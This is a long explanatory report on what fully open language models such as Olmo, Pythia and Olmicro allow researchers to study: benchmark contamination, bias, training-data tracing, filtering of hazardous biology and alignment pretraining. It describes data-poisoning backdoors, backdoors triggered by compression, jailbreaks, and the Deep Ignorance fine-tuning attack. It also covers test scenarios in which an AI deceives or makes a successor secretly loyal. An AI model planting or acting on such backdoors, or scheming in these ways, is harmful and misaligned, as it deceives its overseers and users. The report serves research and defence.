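The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP figure. In a comparison with human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The judge was given 100 candidates per problem from each dataset, so even if the second check cut the error rate to 1%, about 63% of problems would get at least one false duplicate from a single dataset. Errors matter much less for MBPP, where about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The team calls its figures lower bounds because it searched so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates.

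To find out whether training on paraphrases of test questions raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples of Olmo 3's post-training data. They then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by paraphrases of questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half, which was not paraphrased, the contaminated version beat the clean one by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The models had apparently learned to answer MuSR questions in general, not just the paraphrased ones.

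This doesn't mean that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is 11 points too high. The team found no duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched, and took the rate of paraphrases from MBPP. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The effect also varied between tests. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points.

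It is also unclear what should count as cheating. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise for people learning to program. Training on paraphrases of MBPP also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model was learning to program rather than learning a particular test.

Even training on exact copies of test questions doesn't always raise a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs for Olmo 3, one with test questions removed from the data and one without. Removing them lowered scores substantially on some tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely into the data, and the model trained on the leaked copies did no better on it. Finding a test in the training data is therefore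 a reason to recheck the score, but it doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

The same problem could affect safety tests. A model trained on paraphrases of a test for refusing dangerous requests might pass the test and still answer other kinds of dangerous requests. Testing the model on new questions would expose this, and searching the training data would show which existing tests to distrust.

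Spiesberger and colleagues say it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. They warn that punishing Ai2 for what its openness revealed would discourage other developers from publishing.

### Clinical bias and drug names

Ai2 said in its July 2026 post that a fully open model was "essential" to the paraphrase study and three others. That is true of the search for paraphrases, but less true of the studies on medicine.

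Ai2 doesn't name the study of clinical bias, but its description fits *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked an early OLMo model to invent patients with particular diseases. It made 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 64% and 76% in American studies. The team then recorded the internal activity that the word "Male" produced in one sentence and inserted it into the model while it was writing about a patient. Inserting a strengthened copy at one middle layer made every patient with either disease male. Information about race was more spread out in the model and harder to change.

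The team used the same technique to test the model's medical judgements. It took hospital notes that didn't state the patient's sex and changed only the model's internal activity, so that it represented either a woman or a man. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the activity represented a woman. In a similar test on race, the difference between Black and white patients was 8.25 points.

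These findings about safety are useful, but the experiments rely on the weights. Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo over GPT-4 because they needed access to the model's internals, which Llama or Qwen would also have provided. OLMo's training data would help researchers investigate whether the model exaggerates because its training text does, for example by letting them count how often texts about sarcoidosis describe women.

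Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, did use the data, for one part of a larger study. Drug names often end in a syllable that marks their class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. The team invented names like "dimicillin" and found that models often described the imaginary drugs as if they were real. It then measured how far models rely on the ending when they judge 653 real drugs. For each drug, the team made versions of the name with a false stem, a false ending or both, and recorded the probability the model gave to the right definition, or to the drug being real. The reliance on the ending is

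(false stem, real ending − both false) ÷ (real name − both false).

If the probabilities were 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 for a name with only the ending real, and 0.1 for the fully false name, the score would be 0.75, so the ending alone would account for three quarters of what the model gets from the name. A model can confuse real drugs that have high scores. For example, Olmo 3 confused antazoline with naphazoline and described one drug using the other's mechanism.

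Mo and colleagues then counted how often each real drug appears in Olmo 3's training text. In multiple-choice questions, the model relied on the ending slightly less for drugs that appeared more often, with a rank correlation of −0.21. Open-ended questions showed no clear relationship. The multiple-choice correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank, and rare drugs may differ from common ones in other ways. Ai2's checkpoints also showed that the model learned the endings early in training and the individual drugs later.

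A hospital could find these confusions by testing each drug on any model it can run. The counts are mostly useful for deciding where to look first. So in both medical studies, the weights were enough to find the fault, and the data helped or could help explain it.

### Matching a model's output to its training text

Counting drug names in trillions of tokens requires a fast search engine. Ai2 uses infini-gram, which *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced. It builds an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so the program can find them without reading the whole text.

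Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on this index that compares a model's answer with its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
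3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the whole answer.

The first three steps, which do most of the computing, take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. A reader couldn't learn about that match from the score alone, although most of the solution may still have been new.

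Liu and colleagues state that a matching document should not be read as a cause of the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model could have learned it from any or all of them. The text that mattered most may have used different words, in which case the tool won't find it. Methods that estimate how much each document influenced an answer need far too much computing to run on trillions of tokens. The direct test is to retrain the model without the documents.

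In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) tried the tool on a question whose answer he knew. He asked Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him, and its reasoning included two false claims, that he had co-founded the company Cohere and that he had worked at Anthropic. The tool found documents containing stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", including one from a page about somebody else. None of the documents he saw were related to him.

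This is a poor result for a user who wants to know where a false claim came from. But a model that invents a fact may be combining pieces of many texts, and then there is no source to find. A more useful search would look for Willison's name near "Cohere". Finding nothing would suggest that the model made up the connection rather than repeating someone's mistake. People need the data to run that search, and they also need to choose what to search for instead of relying on automatic phrase matching.

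### Documents planted to corrupt a model

Someone could try to sabotage a model by putting harmful text on the web and waiting for developers to collect it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. They also found that larger models did not need more documents. Willison thinks this makes open training data "an even bigger deal", because nobody can audit the data behind most open-weight models.

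If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, they become harder to find as datasets grow. They would make up about one in 13 million of the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2. A random 1% sample, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues took from Olmo 3's pretraining data, would contain two or three of the poisoned documents on average and have an 8% chance of containing none.

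Open data is most useful once somebody suspects a trigger. Suppose a user notices that a model produces nonsense whenever an odd phrase appears. Anyone with an infini-gram index of the training data could, in seconds, find every document containing that phrase, see what follows it and work out which websites it came from. With only the weights, a tester could confirm that the phrase sets off the behaviour, but not learn who planted it or whether the same source had planted other triggers.

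Finding an unknown trigger is much harder because a program that searches trillions of tokens for suspicious documents would also flag harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one document in a million, people would have to read about 3,200 false alarms to find the 250 real cases, which a small team could do. At one in a thousand, there would be 3.2 million false alarms. A simple filter's error rate may be closer to one in a thousand, because the web is full of innocent text that looks strange, such as spam, error messages and broken pages. Investigators had a list of known abuse images to match against LAION-5B, but they have no such list for backdoors.

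A developer can run all these searches privately, and has good reason to look for text planted by outsiders. Publishing the data can also protect other developers, since many of them collect pages from Common Crawl and could check their own data for any planted text found in Olmo's. But published data and filters also let an attacker see which kinds of pages get through the filters.

### Inferring training data from a model's behaviour

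Outsiders can learn a fair amount about closed training data by measuring how well a model predicts a text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words in the text.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity to estimate how recent a model's knowledge is. Developers usually announce one cutoff date, but someone who asks for tax advice needs to know whether the model has learned the latest rules. The team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best. For Pythia and two other models trained on the same dataset, that month matched the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The RedPajama model best predicted versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

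This part of the work needed no training data, but to explain the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of public training text. They found that new Common Crawl snapshots contain many old pages, and that programs that delete duplicates miss copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were older than the 2023 copy. A developer who knows this can fix the mismatch by removing old versions or repeating the new one.

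With open data, the team could also compare the method's estimates with the documents in the training sets, which confirmed that the method worked. The team tried the method on models with closed data too, but left those results out of the main paper because it could not verify them. Ai2's description of a fully open model as essential is fair, but the study did not need OLMo specifically, because much of it relied on other models with public data.

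A related technique, membership inference, tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most versions rely on perplexity, so they have trouble distinguishing text in the training data from text that is merely easy to predict. Even a correct result can mislead someone about where the model's developers got the text. For example, the developers of Falcon excluded Wikipedia's own website from their web data, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text in it that other sites had copied.

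The partial questions that Wu and colleagues used are another kind of membership test. Their results give some idea of how reliable it is, because two of the mathematics benchmarks were too new for either model to have seen.

| Test | Could the models have seen it? | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
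| AIME 2024 | Yes | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | No | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | No | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

*Share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B completed word for word.*

When the models saw 80% of a problem, they completed between 5% and 17% of the new ones exactly, presumably because the last few words were easy to guess. Llama's 17.8% on MATH-500 is therefore hard to interpret. With 60% shown, neither model completed any of the new problems, so Qwen's 54.6% is very hard to explain as guessing. Llama's 3.8% is 19 problems, so it may have seen a few of them before too.

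These figures measure only false alarms. Nobody outside Alibaba can say which problems were in Qwen's data, so the figures can't show how often the test misses text that a model trained on. Researchers can measure that rate only on models with public data, such as Pythia or Olmo, and it could be different for Qwen. Spiesberger and colleagues also expect tests of this kind to miss paraphrases, because the tests generally look for matching words.

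Membership tests are therefore more convincing for a large collection than for a single document, and a positive result is more informative than a negative one. The tests can show that a developer probably trained on a well-known exam, but a writer who wants to know whether a model trained on one of her articles may get no useful answer.

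## Safety experiments that need checkpoints and retraining

Olmo 3 relies slightly more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug is rare in its training data, but searching that data can't show that rarity is the cause. To find out how a piece of text affects a model, researchers have to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results.

### How the experiments work

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether pronouns in the training text affect how strongly a model links jobs to men or women. They took checkpoints of four Pythia models from shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Every retrained model relied less on stereotypes in WinoBias, a test that asks which pronoun fits an occupation. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters,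 went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. Comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the datasets would have differed in many other ways.

Other experiments follow much the same steps:

1. Start from a checkpoint, or from random weights if the change has to affect the whole of training.
2. Remove, replace or add one kind of text.
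3. Keep the architecture, the settings, the order of the remaining text and the total number of tokens the same.
4. Train an unchanged version for comparison, unless one already exists.
5. Give both versions the same post-training, if any, and the same tests.

Starting from a late checkpoint saves most of the cost of retraining, but the model has already learned from the original text. Only a run from scratch can show what a model would be like if it had never seen that text.

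To resume a run properly, researchers need the training code, the data, a record of which text went into each batch, and the optimizer state, as well as a checkpoint's weights. The optimizer state is the running information the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 open-weight releases met their criteria for training code or replicable data, so outsiders can't rerun any of them with one thing changed.

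Retraining results also vary by chance, even when runs start from the same initial weights, as Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* shows. A small difference in results between two versions may therefore be due to chance. The best safeguard is to train each version several times, which few teams can afford.

### How a model learns and forgets a fact

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) is the OLMo study that the Open Source Initiative cites as an example of an advantage of open source AI. The researchers chose OLMo because its checkpoints, optimizer states and batch records were all public.

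The team had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. These facts could not have appeared in earlier training data, so any recall of them came from the experiment. The team resumed training from checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models and inserted the passages into the original batches. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

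After each step, the team measured the probability the model gave to the key words in 15 test sentences per passage. Five of the sentences came from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from different sentences.

Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the right words jumped and then faded. A model learns a fact when these small gains build up faster than they fade. The larger model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one, but late checkpoints learned no faster than early ones.

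To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain remained after a passage's last appearance, using log probabilities:

share retained = (current value − value before the first appearance) ÷ (peak value − value before the first appearance)

The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled. For example, if 60% of the gain remained after 100 steps and 50% after 200, about 40% would remain after 400. Models forgot word-for-word repeats faster than paraphrases, which may be one reason removing duplicates from training data helps.

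If a fact appears too rarely, the model will forget what it learned from one mention before it sees the next, and more training won't help. The team estimated this limit by extending its forgetting curves, so the exact figures are uncertain. The finding suggests that a safety filter might work even if it misses some hazardous documents, since a model may forget isolated mentions. Relying on this would be risky, because about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor.

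### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

A little fine-tuning can undo refusals learned in post-training, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers built a two-stage filter for the training data. The first stage searches each document for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

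For the main experiments, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it skipped the classifier in pretraining and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. A "strong" version also dropped every flagged document in the final stage of training, while a "weak" version used the classifier in that stage. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from a public web dataset. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

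O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. The team also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

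The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and lasted more than ten times longer than models with the best post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a harmful subject. It soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked.

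This is strong evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but a determined attacker could still get past it. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and running it for longer would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. The team published its models, code and filtered training data but, as a precaution, withheld the documents its filter removed.

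Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to find the right paper could read it themselves. That is less reassuring when the model is strong enough to combine fifty papers into a plan than when it is weak.

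Removing text from the training data seems to work better against knowledge than against bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. Image generators may have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only safe data made every model tested produce more unsafe images, including models whose original training data had been filtered.

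### Training text about AI

Web text contains many stories in which AI deceives people or resists being switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about such behaviour makes it more likely to choose that behaviour. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered model came from *Deep Ignorance*, and reusing it saved most of the compute for a training run, about 20,000 GPU-hours.

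Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the model being tested. For two of the models, the team added synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the training text. These documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios. The team based the other scenarios on textbooks and wrote no documents for them.

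| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training, mostly on data that Ai2 had published with Olmo 3. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The latter also lost about four points on average across seven tests of general ability.

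The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions in the same format, and choosing the right option in a quiz is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The effect of negative stories is less clear than that of positive ones. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model.

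Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach values more directly. They took 500 billion tokens from Ai2's Dolma 3 and added short comments to about 10% of the documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the document in light of a written constitution. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only near the end. Both trained on the same words, so only the timing differed. A third model trained without comments.

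After identical post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start made risky choices in moral dilemmas about AI less often than the other models. Its rate was 19 percentage points lower than that of the model trained on them only late, and 18 points lower than that of the model trained without them. Timing mattered less for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model trained on the comments late resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the one trained on them early.

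The benefit in the dilemmas depended on the post-training data. It appeared when the example answers used the same reflective style as the comments, but not when the team used ordinary answers to the same prompts. Giving the models identical post-training makes the comparison fair, but a different choice of data could have hidden the effect. Someone who wants to explain a model's values therefore needs to see both its pretraining and post-training data.

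To check where the values came from, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on the comments from the start still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while the model trained without comments never did. This is good evidence that some of what the model learned in pretraining survived post-training.

The two studies had different results on timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents in only the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2%). In the other study, late comments didn't help with the dilemmas. The teams used different texts, tests and post-training, any of which might explain the difference. Both teams published their models, so a third team could run each team's tests on the other's models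 without paying for new pretraining.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the case for starting early. It finds that patterns of internal activity linked to character traits appear very early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. The study needed a series of checkpoints but no retraining.

### Model suites from Pythia to Olmicro

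A model suite is a family of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. It lets researchers see whether a behaviour depends on model size and when it appears during training.

Pythia has 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one set of eight on a public dataset called the Pile, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints per model, including ten from the first 512 steps, when a model changes quickly.

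Biderman and colleagues used the suite to test whether models memorise more of what they read late in training. They found that the position of a passage made little difference, so putting private text at the beginning doesn't keep a model from memorising it. They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became better at questions about common subjects than about rare ones, but only after about 45% of training. Smaller models showed little sign of this. Someone who studied only the final weights of one model would not have seen when the change happened.

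By 2026 Pythia was outdated. Its largest model scores about as well as chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents a replacement in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints and inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight GPUs, and the largest takes about a week on 128. A university could therefore repeat a small run many times with different data. Ai2 also suggests branching from a checkpoint to test another training recipe, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

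Olmicro is less tightly controlled than Pythia because its models were pretrained on different amounts of text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. A difference between these two models could therefore come from their size or from the amount of text. Comparing checkpoints at the same number of tokens would partly solve this problem. Most of Olmicro's layers also use a recurrent design instead of standard attention, so researchers should check important findings on an ordinary Transformer.

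### Whether the results apply to frontier models

The models in these experiments are very small by current standards. Each *Deep Ignorance* training run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, took more than 140 times as many.

Some effects grow with model size, at least over the range tested. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The fraction was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents instead. Both methods worked better as the models got larger. In Minder and colleagues' study, the advantage of early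 comments over late ones in the dilemmas rose from about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 19 at 3 billion, although the larger model was also trained on five times as much text.

Small experiments can therefore underestimate an effect or miss it. Rathi and Radford couldn't use medical exams to judge their smallest models, because even the unfiltered ones did too badly. Small experiments can also overestimate an effect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, and found that with enough computing power, using no filter worked best. This isn't direct evidence about hazardous text, but it shows that advice about filtering can reverse as models grow. Larger models may also learn more from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

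Ordinary test scores are easier to predict. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. Nobody has shown that a model's response to a moral dilemma follows such a smooth trend, and two model sizes aren't enough to establish one.

Post-training is another obstacle. Neither alignment study used reinforcement learning, which can weaken a model's values. Some frontier laboratories now use about as much computing for it as for pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' study, even mild further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

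The filtering results seem more likely to carry over to larger models than the values results. Several teams have found that models struggle to recover knowledge that was filtered out of their training data, and the effect has held as models grew. The values studies reach different conclusions about timing and rely on multiple-choice tests easy enough for small models. They give a frontier laboratory good reason to try the method, but they are weak evidence that a model trained this way can be trusted.

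Frontier developers could settle much of this by repeating the experiments at full size and publishing the results. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, several developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they evaluated the results. If one of these developers releases a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model on hazardous text and see how quickly it learns. But without an unfiltered version to compare it with, they can't tell how much of its resistance came from the filtering.

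## What the training and inference software adds

Retraining a model with one thing changed requires working software as well as data and checkpoints. Software also matters to people who don't train models, because the programs that run and test a model affect its answers and scores.

### Five layers of software

| Layer | What the programs do | Open examples | What developers often keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
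| Data preparation | Extract, filter, deduplicate and mix text | Marin's Datakit, Ai2's tools | Filters and mixing proportions |
| Distributed training | Split one training run across many processors | Megatron-LM, Ai2's OLMo code | Versions tuned for their own machines |
| Reinforcement learning | Run many attempts at a task, grade them and update the model | SkyRL, verl, Miles | Large-scale systems, tasks and graders |
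| Inference | Run the finished model for users | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | Their own serving systems |
| Evaluation | Give the model tests and calculate scores | EleutherAI's evaluation harness, OLMES | Internal tests and exact prompts |

Inference software is the most open layer, since a developer that wants people to use its weights needs public software that can run them. Training code is much scarcer, and in the audit by Islam and Zaman, only the 14 more open releases met the criterion for it. Some of that gap comes from how they sorted the models, which was partly by access to code. Data preparation falls in between. Fourteen of the 27 open-weight releases included the reasons for how the data was processed, and ten included a description of the methods.

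Switzerland's Apertus is one of the fullest releases. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 code repositories for data preparation, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. Some are modified copies of other people's programs, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, so even a national project could build on existing software.

Published code can reveal weaknesses that a summary would leave out. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin prepared 152 open datasets for its largest run. The software deleted 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then 13.66 billion tokens in documents that shared an exact 13-word sequence with a test. A developer could accurately call the result "decontaminated", but anyone who knows the rule can see that it would miss paraphrased test questions, the problem Spiesberger and colleagues found in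 Olmo 3's data.

### Different results from the same weights

A chat template is a short program that wraps a user's message in markers before the model reads it. One setting in Apertus 1.5's template makes the model reason at length before it answers. Turning this setting on raises the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points without changing the weights. A safety tester who left it off could miss a dangerous ability.

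Inference software can change a model's answers even when every setting is the same. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The team had turned off random sampling, so the answers should have matched, but the model gave 80 different ones. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. When the team rewrote the operations involved, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

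The evaluation program can matter even more. Hugging Face reported in 2023 that Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when the program looked at which letter, A to D, the model chose. It scored 48.8% when a different program compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Both methods are reasonable, but the 15-point gap is larger than many of the differences between rival models, so a published score is hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

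### Hosted and compressed copies

Many people who use an open-weight model never run it themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that Moonshot's guide for Kimi K2 specifies at least 16 GPUs for one common configuration, so most customers pay a hosting company instead. The host may run an older checkpoint, a cheaper model or a compressed copy without telling anyone.

Customers can check a host by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes sending both the same 1,024 prompts and measuring how much their probabilities for each token differ. It converts the difference to a score out of 100, labels 99.5 or above "faithful", and flags anything below 95 as compressed or modified. Moonshot has a checking tool for hosts of its Kimi models. These methods work better against careless hosts than dishonest ones. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites research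 that found that checks based on a model's output are unreliable when a host substitutes a compressed copy or switches models only some of the time.

Compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits, also creates a safety problem. *Broken on Arrival* mentions attacks in which a model misbehaves only after someone compresses it. A laboratory could test the original weights thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while the public downloads a harmful compressed version.

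Rebuilding the compressed file from the original weights is also an unreliable way to check for tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports four honest attempts to rebuild one compressed model, using two kinds of computer and two versions of the software. They produced three different files, and none matched the published one. Converting the developer's weights to another file format, a simpler step, reproduced exactly in the one case tested. A mismatch in a compressed file therefore isn't evidence of tampering unless the publisher recorded the exact software and settings.

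### Whether code proves where the weights came from

Published training code has a similar weakness. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network X's published code, points out that outsiders can't confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. A model developer could likewise publish clean code and data after training on something else.

An honest developer would fail a check that repeated the training and compared the weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of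 processor split them differently. Over a long training run, the rounding differences grow and produce different weights.

Rerunning the training is also expensive. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that Marin's 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the training used 11 Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs each. Eleven weeks on those machines comes to about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or $3 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and newer chips usually cost more. A rerun with similar scores would suggest that the published recipe is roughly right, but it wouldn't rule out 250 poisoned documents in the training data.

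Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data are proposed records that let a verifier check a developer's account of the training with less computation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *OPEN-1B* that these methods give only a probable answer and could miss a backdoor planted with a few documents. Their company, Gensyn, instead trained a small model so that anyone can repeat any training step and get exactly the same result.

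Gensyn's software makes every processor add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. It also fixes the order of the training text, however many GPUs are in use. During training it recorded a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's complete state, after each step. An auditor then works as follows:

1. Start from the published state of the model before the chosen step.
2. Reconstruct the text that the 48 GPUs used in that step.
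3. Repeat their calculations one after another on a single machine, which can be an ordinary computer.
4. Combine the results in the original order and update the weights.
5. Compare the new fingerprint with the published one.

Any undisclosed text in that step would change the fingerprint. The median step took 28 seconds for most of the run, so one GPU of the same type would need roughly 20 minutes to repeat such a step. Checking all 80,957 steps takes about as much computing as the original training, and Gensyn hopes many volunteers will share the work.

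Auditors would have to check nearly every training step, because if a developer slipped secret text into one step, the later steps would still replay correctly from the altered weights. A thousand auditors who each picked a step at random would together have only about a 1% chance of finding that step.

The method also makes training almost seven times slower. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary software processed 1.14 million tokens a second, compared with 169,400 for Gensyn's software with fingerprinting. OPEN-1B took 27.8 days to train and could have taken about four. The same slowdown would have raised the cost of training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model from $2.75 million to about $18 million. Donaghy and colleagues give the slowdown as about five times, but that excludes fingerprinting, which they expect to make much faster. Gensyn could afford to train on only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2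 used for OLMo 2 1B, and its model averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

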